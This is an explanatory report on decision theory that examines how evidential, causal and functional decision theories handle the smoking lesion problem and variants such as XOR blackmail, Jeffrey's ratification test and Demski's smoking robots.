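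The assumption holds exactly in another version of the story, where everybody enjoys smoking. Two people in the same LessWrong discussion found that they had different versions in mind. One took the FDT paper to mean that only people with the lesion enjoy smoking, while the other thought that in the usual version everybody would enjoy it and some choose not to. If everybody values a cigarette at $1,000, the lesion makes no difference to the input, and there is only one function, which returns "smoke". But then all FDT agents smoke, and the lesion has no influence on who does. Yudkowsky and Soares need the difference in taste to preserve that influence.

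Only one way of adjusting these assumptions makes the agent refrain, and it is rather contrived. Suppose that both functions must return the same output, and that the agent counts the −$1 a cigarette would be worth to her if she didn't have the lesion. The gain from smoking becomes p × $1,000 − (1 − p) × $1, which is negative if p is below 1 in 1,001. An agent who thought the lesion that rare would refrain because she probably dislikes cigarettes, not because of cancer, whose probability is the same in both sums.

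### What the lesion changes

The lesion makes people smoke by changing the utility function that goes into the general rule every FDT agent follows, so that a different act comes out. If "algorithm" means that rule, it is therefore wrong to summarize FDT's answer by saying that the lesion affects the agent's desires but not the output of her algorithm.

The slogan is true if "algorithm" means F(like) with its input already included, as in the notation of Levinstein and Soares. The output of F(like) is then a fixed mathematical fact, and the lesion only makes the agent run F(like) rather than F(dislike). Similarly, entering 6288 + 1049 on a calculator instead of 6288 + 1048 changes the display from 7336 to 7337 but does not change the value of either sum.

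Even on this reading, the slogan does not explain why the agent should smoke. In a variant of the problem, a surgeon examines people with the lesion long before they choose, predicts perfectly what each of them will do, and repairs the arteries of those who will refrain, which cuts their risk of cancer from 99% to 1%. The lesion still affects desire but not what F(like) returns. But with p at 0.5 and q at 0, the agent now expects $990,000 if F(like) returns "refrain" and only $500,500 if it returns "smoke". She should refrain, because the surgeon's prediction makes her chance of getting cancer depend on the output of her decision function.

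The verdict therefore rests on the fact that cancer is not downstream of either function's output. *Smoking Lesion*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, gives the right reason: the agent's decision procedure has no influence on whether she gets cancer, and she prefers smoking either way. (The entry stipulates that she has this preference, so it describes the agent who runs F(like).)

Even a very weak dependence would change the answer. Suppose that returning "smoke" instead of "refrain" raised the agent's overall probability of cancer by d. Smoking would then be worth p × $1,000 − d × $1,000,000 more than refraining, which is negative once d exceeds p/1,000. If p is 0.5, an increase of more than 0.05 percentage points would make her refrain.

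Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws much the same arrows without trying to defend FDT. He models decision problems with the equations that statisticians use for causal inference. His graph of the smoking lesion includes a variable for the decision theory that a person follows. The lesion has no arrow to this variable, and the variable can affect cancer only through the act. He allows smoking itself to cause some cancer, to keep the example general. In his graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs directly from the decision theory to the prediction, and he calls this the most important difference between the two.

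His variable stands for the theory a person follows and F for what a function returns, so the two do not match exactly. But he too finds that which theory does better depends on the direct arrow. He compares theories by imagining that a policy-maker gets a whole population to adopt one of them. In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, a population of EDT agents does better than one of CDT agents if the change of theory shifts the probability of a two-boxing prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The smoking lesion has no such shift, and he proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT there, provided that people's beliefs about their own population are correct.

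The two models differ in how the lesion makes people smoke. In Sjölander's model, the lesion has no direct effect on utility, and an EDT or CDT agent's theory and beliefs fully determine what she does. He points out that the lesion can then influence smoking only if some people in the population follow neither theory. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, the lesion affects who smokes even if everyone follows FDT, because it changes what people want.

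## Whether evidential decision theory also smokes

The tickle defence, which would let the EDT agent smoke, takes its name from the urge, or "tickle", that a would-be smoker feels before she decides. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz describes it as the standard response to the charge that EDT gives bad advice about smoking. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The lesion leads people to smoke only by affecting their desires and beliefs.
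2. The agent knows her own desires and beliefs.
3. Therefore, once she has taken them into account, her act is no further evidence about the lesion.

The acts then differ only by $1,000 worth of pleasure, so the EDT agent smokes.

### How an urge screens off the lesion

In an invented population of 1,000 people, half have the lesion. Of the people with the lesion, 90% feel an urge to smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. Among people who feel the urge, 80% smoke, and among those who don't, 10% smoke. Both smoking rates are the same with and without the lesion, as the first premise requires.

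| Group | People | With the lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smoke | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Urge, refrain | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| No urge, smoke | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| No urge, refrain | 450 | 45 | 10% |
| All smokers | 450 | 365 | 81% |
| All who refrain | 550 | 135 | 25% |

A researcher who never asked about urges would see only the last two rows, where smokers have the lesion more than three times as often as other people. But the agent knows whether she feels the urge, so she should compare herself with people who are like her in that respect. If she feels it, she has a 90% chance of having the lesion whether or not she smokes. Statisticians say that the urge "screens off" smoking from the lesion. Since cancer depends on the lesion and not on smoking, the urge screens off smoking from cancer too:

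P(cancer | urge, smoke) = P(cancer | urge, refrain)

On the figures used so far, refraining is better than smoking by $980,000 × (s − r) − $1,000, where s and r are the probabilities of the lesion given smoking and given refraining. Refraining is better by about $553,000 for someone who ignores urges, but smoking is better by $1,000 for someone who feels the urge, because s and r are then both 0.9.

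The agent does not need to know whether she has the lesion. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, places the tickle, or urge to smoke, on the causal path from a smoking gene to smoking, and points out that conditioning on it removes the correlation just as conditioning on the gene would. The urge is evidence that she has the lesion, but she already has that evidence when she decides whether to smoke.

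Weirich (2015) reviews *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a book in which the philosopher Arif Ahmed defends EDT, partly with the tickle defence. Ahmed thinks both premises hold in realistic versions of the smoking problem, because we know of many substances that affect what people want and of none that affects their choices without affecting their wants. He concludes that a case with a noticeable tickle does not test the two older theories against each other, because both recommend smoking.

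The premises have to be close to certain because the stakes are so unequal. Suppose the agent thinks there is a small chance that the premises fail, and that smoking would then be as strong a sign of the lesion as it is in the whole population, where s and r are 57 points apart. By the formula above, she refrains if that chance is as high as about 1 in 550.

Causal theorists also complain that the EDT agent gets the right answer by copying CDT. Vassend argues that sophisticated versions of EDT in effect condition on whatever variables confound the link between act and outcome, and that identifying those variables requires a causal picture. An evidentialist can reply that the agent in the table needed no such picture, because EDT always requires her to use all her evidence, including her own craving. This seems fair for the smoking lesion, where she can hardly overlook the relevant fact. But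 Vassend also thinks that a theory of rational action should give the right reasons as well as the right verdicts, and the two agents still have different reasons for smoking. The CDT agent smokes because smoking can't hurt her, while the EDT agent does so because she would learn nothing new from it.

### Eells's deliberating agent

Not everyone who is about to smoke feels a distinct urge. Ellery Eells, who developed the defence in the early 1980s, argued that a sufficiently reflective agent always has something that can take the urge's place in the argument. As Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells assumes that a hidden cause can make a rational person perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act her best option. He also assumes that she knows this. The facts about her own beliefs and desires, which he calls a "metatickle",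 then screen off her act from the hidden cause.

In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion makes the agent value cigarettes, and she weighs her options and concludes that she should smoke. If she knows her own values and how likely she thinks each outcome is, she can predict this conclusion, so acting on it gives her no new evidence about the lesion.

Huttegger finds a gap in this argument. Eells's basic version leaves it unclear whether the metatickle consists of the beliefs the agent starts with or those she reaches by thinking. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT in *The Logic of Decision*, said that the beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation count, since she acts on those. But this requires an account of how she arrives at them, and her deliberation may not lead to smoking.

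Brian Skyrms noticed that deliberation involves a feedback loop. An agent's expectation about what she will do is evidence about the world, so it changes how good her options look, which in turn changes what she expects to do. Suppose someone from the invented population has not thought about her urges. At the start, she gives herself a 45% chance of smoking and so a 50% chance of having the lesion. Refraining looks better by $553,000, so she becomes more confident that she will refrain. When her probability of smoking has fallen to 10%, her probability of having the lesion has fallen to about 30%, and it drops to 25% as she approaches certainty that she will refrain. If smoking would still be as strong a sign of the lesion as it was at the start, refraining looks better at every step, so she ends up certain of her choice and doesn't smoke.

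According to Huttegger, Skyrms showed that the kind of deliberation Eells and Jeffrey had in mind does not reliably make EDT agree with CDT, even granting their other assumptions. Huttegger then changes one of those assumptions and gets much wider agreement. In his models, the theories conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective, which roughly means she doubts that her deliberation will settle what she does. So Eells's conclusion may be right for an agent in full control of herself, but it depends on a particular model of how she deliberates.

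### Jeffrey's ratification test

In 1983 Jeffrey proposed another way to let the EDT agent smoke. He held that a rational agent should choose only acts she could ratify, meaning acts that would still look best to her if she supposed that she had decided on them. He treated a decision and the act that carries it out as separate events, so the agent can suppose that she decides one thing and does another. If the lesion affects her decision, then once she supposes that she has decided, her act gives no further evidence about the lesion.

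With the shares from the whole population in the table above, her expected utilities, to the nearest thousand, are:

| What she supposes she has decided | She refrains | She smokes |
|---|---|---|
| To refrain | $749,000 | $750,000 |
| To smoke | $195,000 | $196,000 |

If she has decided to refrain, she probably doesn't have the lesion, and she would be $1,000 better off if she smoked after all, so she cannot ratify refraining. If she has decided to smoke, she probably has the lesion, but changing her mind would not help, so she can ratify smoking.

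A strict evidentialist might wonder why she should follow this test over her original calculation. Deciding to refrain is still better news than deciding to smoke, by more than half a million dollars. The test compares the acts within each row, holding the probability of the lesion fixed, as a causal theorist would have had her do from the start.

Ratification also gives no answer in some problems. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, refer to cases from Andy Egan in which it forbids every available act. The same happens in Death in Damascus, a tale that Yudkowsky and Soares retell. Death has predicted where a man will be tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. The man can't ratify either decision, because if he has decided to stay in Damascus, he would do better to flee to Aleppo, and if he has decided on Aleppo, he would do better to stay.

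An evidentialist who wants to keep one-boxing in Newcomb's problem can't do so under Jeffrey's test. An agent who has decided to take one box should expect to find $1 million in it, and would get another $1,000 by taking both, so she can't ratify taking only one. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that Jeffrey's test and Eells's metatickle both produce an agent who smokes and takes two boxes, as CDT does.

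### A population in which nobody smokes

So far the agent has taken her statistics from people who smoke or abstain for ordinary reasons. Suppose instead that everyone follows EDT, that nobody can tell what they desire, and that everyone believes smokers usually have the lesion. Then nobody smokes, including the half of the population with the lesion, so the correlation everyone relied on in deciding to abstain does not exist.

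Yudkowsky and Soares raise this problem with their own example. They say that the probabilities they gave the EDT agent amount to a lie ("lies to her!"). To make her beliefs accurate, one would have to put her among people who decide differently than she does, and hide both that fact and her own desires from her.

The difficulty is choosing the agent's reference class, the group whose statistics she should apply to herself. Most smokers in a whole country may have the lesion, but it doesn't follow that most smokers who follow EDT have it, and the story includes no smokers who follow EDT. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020), a survey of decision problems that very capable AI systems might get wrong, makes the general point that EDT goes wrong when a worse choice is correlated with a better outcome within the group an agent takes herself to belong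 to. If she is mistaken about her group, she could be led to do almost anything.

One might try to fill in the missing figure by supposing that EDT agents occasionally smoke by accident. If the accidents are unrelated to the lesion, smoking is not evidence of it, and an agent who expects to enjoy a cigarette should smoke one. If the lesion causes the accidents, smoking is evidence of it, so everyone continues to refrain, and their beliefs are now true. But then the lesion no longer affects only what people want, because it can also make them smoke against their own judgement.

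Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of how odd such true beliefs can be. An agent may take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 medical check-up. Suppose she expects to take the $1 nearly every time. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray has hit her, so if she follows EDT she takes the $1, and her expectation comes true. CDT and FDT agents take the $100 because they ignore this kind of correlation.

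The population of EDT agents can't simply correct its mistake, either. In the model where people with the lesion value a cigarette at $1,000 and everyone else mildly dislikes it, suppose the agents notice that smoking is no sign of the lesion. Those with the lesion then start to smoke, still without knowing why it appeals to them, and the others don't. Smoking becomes a perfect sign of the lesion, and once the agents notice this, they all stop, which removes the correlation until they no longer believe in it.

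A population of FDT agents does not have this problem. In the same model, smoking correlates perfectly with the lesion, but the agents can all know this without behaving any differently, because they don't use the correlation when deciding whether to smoke.

The contrast disappears, though, if the EDT agents know whether they like smoking. In this model only people with the lesion enjoy smoking, so an agent who finds that she enjoys it knows that she has the lesion. Refraining would be no evidence that she lacks it, so she smokes. An agent who finds that she dislikes smoking refrains to avoid a dollar's worth of displeasure. As a result, the people who smoke and the people who die are the same as in the population of FDT agents.

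Eells objected in 1984 that the smoking lesion is contrived when spelled out, because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and they call the problem "badly confused". They say they included it only for its historical significance, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it. They write that EDT can handle it with a tickle defence and can "rightfully claim abuse".

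This is a significant concession because their reply to the causal theorist relied on the smoking lesion as independent evidence against EDT. If the EDT agent performs poorly only because they gave her false beliefs, they need other evidence.

### XOR blackmail

Their preferred replacement comes from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She also predicts, without error, whether the agent would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

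- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logician's term for exactly one of two things being true.) The letter explains all this, and the agent has just received it. What happens in each case depends on the kind of agent she is:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
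| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

After receiving the letter, the EDT agent reasons that paying would mean she has no termites and refusing would mean she has them, so she pays. But paying does not affect whether she has termites, and people who would pay have them as often as people who would refuse. If one house in a hundred is infested, an agent who would pay loses $10,990 on average, while one who would refuse loses $10,000.

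Self-knowledge does not help the agent here. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so an agent can hope to notice some effect of it on her desires before she acts. Termites do not influence whether people pay, and nothing else influences both. The two are correlated only among people who receive the letter, because of how the predictor chooses the recipients. Even if the agent knew all her desires and beliefs, refusing would still mean that she had termites.

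Ratification doesn't help either. If she supposes that she has decided to pay, refusing would still be a sign of termites, since the predictor foresees what people do and not just what they decide. So paying passes the ratification test. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she refuses only if she gives zero probability to paying, in which case she can't condition on it. They cite James Joyce's remark that a theory has no claim to be correct if it works only when somebody else has already identified the best act and convinced the agent that she will perform it.

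The CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. The CDT agent takes the letter as given and reasons that paying can't affect the termites. The FDT agent reasons that if her decision function returned "pay", she would get the letter in different circumstances, but her house would be no less likely to have termites.

Casper turns the case back into a smoking problem. An honest and all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't. Even with perfect self-knowledge, an EDT agent who hears this refrains, and Casper counts that as a mistake. But his version is close to the A,B-Game, where most people would supposedly pay to press the button that goes with the gene for long life. An evidentialist can defend paying the blackmailer in the same way, since everyone who receives the blackmail and pays has a sound house, and everyone who receives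 it and refuses has termites.

She can also point out that before any letter arrives, EDT favours a policy of refusing. Resolving in advance to refuse is no evidence about termites, and with one house in a hundred infested, it saves her $990 on average. Waiting for the letter before deciding can't be the whole explanation for why she pays, because a CDT agent also waits and still refuses. The EDT agent pays because she treats the correlation between her act and the termites as a reason to act, even though she knows the predictor produced it by choosing whom to write to.

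### Paying for better news

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", since it recommends seeking good news about things people cannot change. Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves it, because FDT also recommends taking one box, and not for the sake of good news. They therefore look for a case in which EDT's answer is wrong according to both CDT and FDT. They think XOR blackmail is such a case, but they want one without an exotic predictor.

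In their case, captors tell a prisoner called John that they have privately flipped a fair coin. They will release him unharmed if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before that, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a device flashes a light, which is green with 90% probability if the coin landed heads and red with 90% probability if it landed tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it will flash red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory of the round, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

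Paying does not affect the coin, but EDT tells him to pay. If he doesn't, the light is an honest signal, and the probability that he faces torture is 90%. If he does, there are two possible sequences. He may see red in both rounds, in which case the second flash is meaningless and the probability of torture is 90%. Or he may see green and then red, in which case the two honest signals cancel out and the probability is 50%. He cannot tell which sequence he is in, so his overall probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. Paying therefore indicates a lower probability of torture than not paying, and the difference is easily worth a dollar.

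The argument depends on an assumption about how John should reason when he doesn't know what time it is. Some philosophers hold that seeing red now tells him only that he sees red at least once. On that view, the probability of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays, so under EDT he can keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by adding another coin, which makes the light bright in one round and dim in the other, so that no two flashes look the same. All the main views about such reasoning then put the probability of torture at 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does.

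The captors torture just as many payers as non-payers. The payers have only arranged to see red more often, so each red light is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people the day before a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends them false warnings at random. Each warning would then be less alarming, but nobody would have fewer migraines. They note that EDT would not recommend paying this fee, though it would welcome the news that one had already paid it. This also makes it hard for an evidentialist to argue that people who follow EDT end up better off. One-boxers usually do get rich, but John's payments only make him a dollar or two poorer.

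The tickle defence seems not to apply here, because the evidence comes from John's choice itself. By choosing to pay, he learns that he also pays in any other round where he sees red, and no feeling beforehand could make that information redundant. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that ratification would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they reject it because it can forbid every option, and they say their target is the classic form of the theory anyway.

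Ahmed defends EDT differently, by disputing what counts as behaving like an ostrich. He would reserve the word for people who tamper directly with their own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that makes them think everything is wonderful, and EDT does not recommend doing that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that it doesn't, and they don't want to argue about the word. They object that John pays only for news. Some readers may instead blame the memory loss, which they regard as a failure of rationality in its own right, but a version with twins who are sure to choose alike raises the same problem without any forgetting.

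### What still separates the two theories

Both replacement cases separate FDT from EDT more convincingly than the smoking lesion does, but in both cases FDT agrees with CDT. Unless a one-boxer already has an argument for taking one box for FDT's reasons, the cases don't help her show that she can one-box without making EDT's mistakes.

FDT is not the only theory that can recommend both one-boxing and smoking. Ahmed defends one-boxing, and he also thinks that an evidential agent smokes in any realistic version of the smoking lesion. He can hold both views if the tickle defence works for a lesion but not for a predictor. This is reasonable because a lesion that acts only on desire leaves traces the agent can notice, while a good predictor may foresee things about her choice that she cannot find by introspection. Isaacs and Levinstein think it is unclear whether the defence extends to Newcomb's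 problem. An evidentialist who wants to both one-box and smoke needs the defence to fail there. She also can't rely on Eells's metatickle or Jeffrey's test, since both would make her take two boxes.

In the smoking case, EDT and FDT both recommend smoking to an agent who knows her own desires, provided that the lesion influences her choice only through those desires. Their reasons differ, and this matters when she does not know her desires perfectly. The EDT agent smokes only if her act would shift the probability of the lesion by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. The FDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's model smokes even though she has no idea whether she likes cigarettes.

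## Agents that cannot observe their own desires

An evidentialist can answer XOR blackmail by having her agent commit to a policy before any letter arrives. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, looked for a case in which early commitment does not help. He found one by repairing the smoking lesion problem, in a post called *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. (To "steelman" an argument is to put it in its strongest form.)

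Demski agrees that the original problem is badly posed, since EDT agents never smoke in it. To repair it and to block the tickle defence, which works only if the agent can notice her own desire, he splits the agent into two parts. One part holds her beliefs, which don't include information about what she wants. The other combines those beliefs with her utility function and picks the act that scores best. The first part has no access to the workings of the second, so her desires drive her choices, but she can learn about them only from what she does.

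### The smoking robots

Demski's agents are robots. Half of them love smoking and gain 10 units of utility from it. The others find it a nuisance and lose 1 unit. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every one of them, whether or not it smokes. All robots count being destroyed as a loss of 100 units. Each robot knows all of this except which kind it is.

| | Hunter kills it | Hunter spares it |
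|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot refrains | −100 | 0 |

A smoke-loving robot that follows CDT will smoke. Smoking doesn't affect the hunter, so the robot gains 10 units by smoking, no matter how likely it thinks it is to die.

The behavior of EDT robots is harder to work out, because what smoking is evidence of depends on which robots smoke. Demski assumes that every robot occasionally acts at random, so there are always a few smokers. As in the original problem, smoke-lovers would smoke if smoking were evidence of nothing, and would stop if they were the only ones who smoked.

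The population settles between these extremes. A commenter on the post calculated that smoke-lovers end up smoking 1.5 times as often as the others, so if random smoking happens once in a thousand choices, they smoke 1.5 times in a thousand. At that point 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers, compared with almost exactly 50% of the robots that refrain. The extra 10 percentage points of risk cancel the 10 units of pleasure, and a smoke-lover expects about −50 either way. (If smoke-lovers make up more than 90% of all robots, many more of them smoke. At 95%, about 53% of them do.)

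Unlike the EDT population in the original problem, Demski's EDT robots have stable behaviour and accurate beliefs about it. They still do worse than the CDT robots. The hunter kills the same robots in both populations, but nearly all the EDT robots that like smoking die without having smoked.

Early commitment can't help, because a robot has its utility function from the day it is built and so has no earlier, more ignorant moment at which to choose a policy. One commenter suggested that the robots might rewrite themselves as CDT robots with access to their own utility functions. Another replied that a robot that dislikes smoking would not want to do this, because it doesn't know that it dislikes smoking and would worry that the new version might smoke. It would rather write a dislike of smoking directly into its successor, but doing that would again be evidence about what it likes.

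### A counterexample to causal decision theory

In another comment, Johannes Treutlein used the hidden utility function to argue against CDT. His robots don't care whether they live or die. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure but later makes it so ill that it loses 100, unless the hunter kills it first. The hunter still kills all the smoke-lovers and nobody else.

| | Hunter kills it | Hunter spares it |
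|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | 10 | −90 |
| Other robot smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Either kind refrains | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of each kind, a smoke-lover that follows CDT calculates

EU(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

and refrains, since refraining is worth 0. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that a robot of the other kind would never smoke, so if it smokes, it is a smoke-lover and will die before it falls ill. It expects about 10 and smokes. This is the better choice, because the hunter does kill every smoke-lover.

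Treutlein's example weakens the argument Demski hoped to make for CDT. Demski had suggested that EDT and CDT would agree for an ideal agent who could observe everything that goes into her decision. When she can't, CDT would compensate by ignoring the correlations that those observations would have screened off. In Treutlein's case, ignoring them discards information the robot needs.

Treutlein attributes the problem to a mismatch in the calculation. When a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is the other kind of robot, it still values that outcome as a smoke-lover would. He points out that an agent unsure of its desires would ordinarily evaluate each possibility using the values it would have if that possibility were true. All robots would then do the same calculation and act alike, so their actions would not indicate which kind they are. But their tastes would no longer affect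 what they do. In Demski's problem, smoking would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 more than not smoking, and even the robots that dislike smoking would smoke. In Treutlein's problem, smoking would be worth −45 and no robot would smoke.

Another commenter defended CDT's answer with a story about a magic sword. It leads good people to heroic deeds, which they value at 10, and gives evil people a lifelong itch, which they value at -100. People don't know for certain whether they are good or evil. The commenter argued that if most people are evil, even a good person would be rash to pick up the sword. The problem excludes evidence such as a warm glow at the thought of wielding the sword, from which she could infer that she is good.

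Caution protects nobody here, despite the strong intuition in its favor. An evil person gains nothing from the sword whatever she believes, so her calculation never returns "take it". The disagreement is over what a good person should suppose when she considers taking the sword. She could suppose that she takes it whichever kind of person she is. Or she could suppose that a calculation using a good person's values returns "take it", in which case only good people would take the sword.

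In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, an FDT agent supposes the latter. Their formula gives smoking an advantage of 0.5 × 10 = 5 for a smoke-lover in Treutlein's problem, because the output of F(like) controls the robot only if it is a smoke-lover. The advantage is also 5 in Demski's problem. Treutlein was unsure whether any relative of CDT could handle his case, but FDT gets both cases right when given this graph.

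### Demski's attempts at a repair

Demski came to accept that CDT discards too much information. He illustrates this with an absent-minded football fan who can never remember which team he supports. When the fan buys a team's mug on impulse, it is nearly always his own team's, and he would hate any other. He now has to decide whether to buy one of several teams' mugs. Under EDT he buys one, since whichever he picks is probably right. Under CDT he treats his favourite team as a hidden cause of his choice and ignores what the choice would reveal about it. Each mug then seems more likely to be wrong than right, so he buys none.

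Demski wanted a rule that lets an agent learn from its act without treating the act as a way to change the past. He first proposed comparing each act with its alternative while holding fixed whatever the act reveals. By that measure, smoking in Treutlein's problem gains 10. But Treutlein showed, and Demski conceded, that refraining could gain more. If no smoke-lovers smoke, a robot that refrains is still equally likely to be either kind, and it calculates that it is 40 units better off than if it had smoked.

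His next rule, as he later recognised, was Jeffrey's ratification test. A smoke-lover's decisions fare as follows:

| | Decides to smoke | Decides to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Demski's robots | Keeps to it | Would rather smoke |
| Treutlein's robots | Keeps to it | Keeps to it |

The rule works for Demski's own robots, since smoking is worth 10 extra units whatever the robot learns. In Treutlein's problem, which Demski calls the suicidal smoking lesion, the rule permits both acts. A smoke-lover that has decided to smoke knows that it will die, so it is willing to go ahead. One that has decided to refrain doesn't know whether it is a smoke-lover, so it is unwilling to risk switching.

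Choosing the permitted act with the higher expected utility would solve this case, but Demski found that it brings back EDT's original mistake. Suppose smoke-lovers hate being smoke-lovers and count it as a loss of 1,000. If the robot decides to smoke, it learns that it is a smoke-lover and expects −990. If it refrains, it remains uncertain, and with even odds it expects −500. It therefore refrains to avoid bad news about itself, even though it is a smoke-lover whatever it does. The extra loss doesn't affect the FDT calculation, because it is the same whatever F(like) returns.

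### When smoking harms the people who like it

This report's own example changes the smoking lesion problem so that CDT and FDT, which both recommend smoking in the original, give different answers. Smoking now causes a painful but temporary illness only in people who have the lesion, and the illness costs them $3,000. One person in five has the lesion (p = 0.2). The rest is the same as in Yudkowsky and Soares's model, with a cigarette worth $1,000 to people with the lesion and −$1 to everyone else.

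Take an agent with the smoker's utilities. The risk of cancer is the same whatever she does, so it drops out, leaving these gains from smoking:

| | Probability | Gain under CDT | Gain under FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has the lesion | 0.2 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| She does not | 0.8 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Expected gain | | $400 | −$400 |

The CDT agent smokes because she sees a large chance of harmless pleasure and a small chance of a net loss. The FDT agent counts only the case in which F(like) controls her action, so she doesn't smoke.

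Refraining is the right choice because every agent with the smoker's utilities has the lesion and would lose $2,000 by smoking. In a town of 1,000 CDT agents, the 200 with the lesion would lose $400,000 in total. Nobody would get the harmless $1,000 pleasure that tempted them, because the agents who could smoke safely don't want to.

More generally, if the illness costs c dollars, the CDT agent gains $1,000 − p × c by smoking, whereas the FDT agent gains p × ($1,000 − c). The probability of the lesion affects the size of the FDT agent's gain but not its sign, so she acts as she would if she knew that she had the lesion, even though she thinks it unlikely.

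Her answer requires that the two functions can vary separately. Let k again be the amount by which F(dislike) becomes more likely to return "smoke" when she supposes that F(like) does. Her expected gain from smoking is −$400 + $800 × k, so she smokes if k is above one half. In the original problem, linking the functions only strengthened the case for smoking. Here a strong link leads to the same mistake under FDT as under CDT. She has good reason to keep k at 0, because F(dislike) is computed with a cigarette worth −$1 and returns "refrain" whatever F(like) returns. But an agent who thought that all FDT agents must decide alike would get this problem wrong.

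A causal theorist might reply that the example adds nothing to an old dispute. Andy Egan described a man who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The man is fairly sure he isn't one, but he believes that only a psychopath would press it. Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that cases like this don't refute CDT if Newcomb's problem hasn't already done so. Someone who takes two boxes without regret could say the same about the $3,000 illness. Her usual excuse is weaker here, though, because these smokers bring the illness on themselves, while two-boxers can blame their poverty on a predictor who emptied the box before they chose.

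### Inferring one's own tastes

The CDT agent would also refrain if she knew that she had the lesion, and her attraction to smoking seems to be evidence that she does. In ordinary life, she should infer from being drawn to a cigarette that she likes cigarettes, and in this model only people with the lesion like them. Her probability of having the lesion should therefore rise from 0.2 to 1. CDT then puts the gain from smoking at −$2,000, so she agrees with the FDT agent.

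The same inference does not change what FDT recommends in the original problem, where smoking causes no illness. When p is 0.2, the inference raises the expected gain from smoking from $200 to $1,000 for an agent who likes smoking, and raises the expected loss from 80 cents to $1 for an agent who doesn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares rule out this inference by stipulation, as Demski does. It is hard to rule out completely, because an agent who can't feel an attraction might still notice which conclusion she is approaching. In the $3,000 case, a CDT agent who is about to conclude that she should smoke could reflect that someone who dislikes smoking would never reach that conclusion, so she must have the lesion and should refrain. But people without the lesion also refrain, so deciding to refrain removes her evidence that she has it. Her probability of having the lesion falls back to 0.2 or less,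 and smoking again looks like the better choice.

So neither choice passes Jeffrey's test. Demski suggests randomising when no act passes, but that doesn't obviously help, since only someone who likes smoking would randomise between smoking and refraining. An agent who knew she was randomising would therefore know that she had the lesion. The FDT agent avoids this problem because she learns nothing about herself from deciding to refrain, and so still has the same reason to refrain.

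### Whether the theory or the design is at fault

Demski admits that his robots are badly designed, and the obvious remedy is to let them know their own utility functions. Then all three theories agree in every case in this section. Smoke-lovers smoke in both Demski's problem and Treutlein's, and people with the lesion refrain when smoking would make them ill.

Other attempts to find a case where EDT and CDT recommend different actions run into the same difficulty. One commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* proposed a sensibly designed agent who can spend 10 units on a calculation that shows whether a risky mission is likely to succeed. The commenter argued that an EDT agent might skip the calculation, because if she found herself attempting the mission, she would infer that she had done the calculation and got good news. The reply was that EDT uses everything the agent knows, including that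 she hasn't done the calculation yet. The commenter withdrew the example, but thought it still showed roughly how bad a design must be before the two theories' recommendations differ.

No agent can observe everything that affects her choices. Demski mentions a cosmic ray that hits a computer and changes its output. But better hardware seems a more sensible protection against that than a different decision theory. CDT might even make things worse by preventing a machine from inferring from its own strange behaviour that it has broken down.

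Schwarz denies that ignorance of one's own desires makes an agent irrational. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, he calls confused Ahmed's suggestion, which draws on Paul Horwich, that nobody could apply a decision rule without full information about her own beliefs and desires. An agent who doesn't know her utilities may be unable to tell which option has the highest expected utility, but decision theory doesn't require her to know that. Demski thinks that his robots are a fair model of one way in which people fail to know their own values, and that they are not unrealistic as an extrapolation of the AI systems of the time.

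If Schwarz is right, one can't dismiss these cases just by calling for a better agent. They are still poor teaching examples, because they depend so heavily on exactly what the agent can't observe. One participant in the discussion of the LessWrong post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* accepts that the smoking lesion still works against EDT, but would prefer an example without hidden assumptions about self-knowledge.

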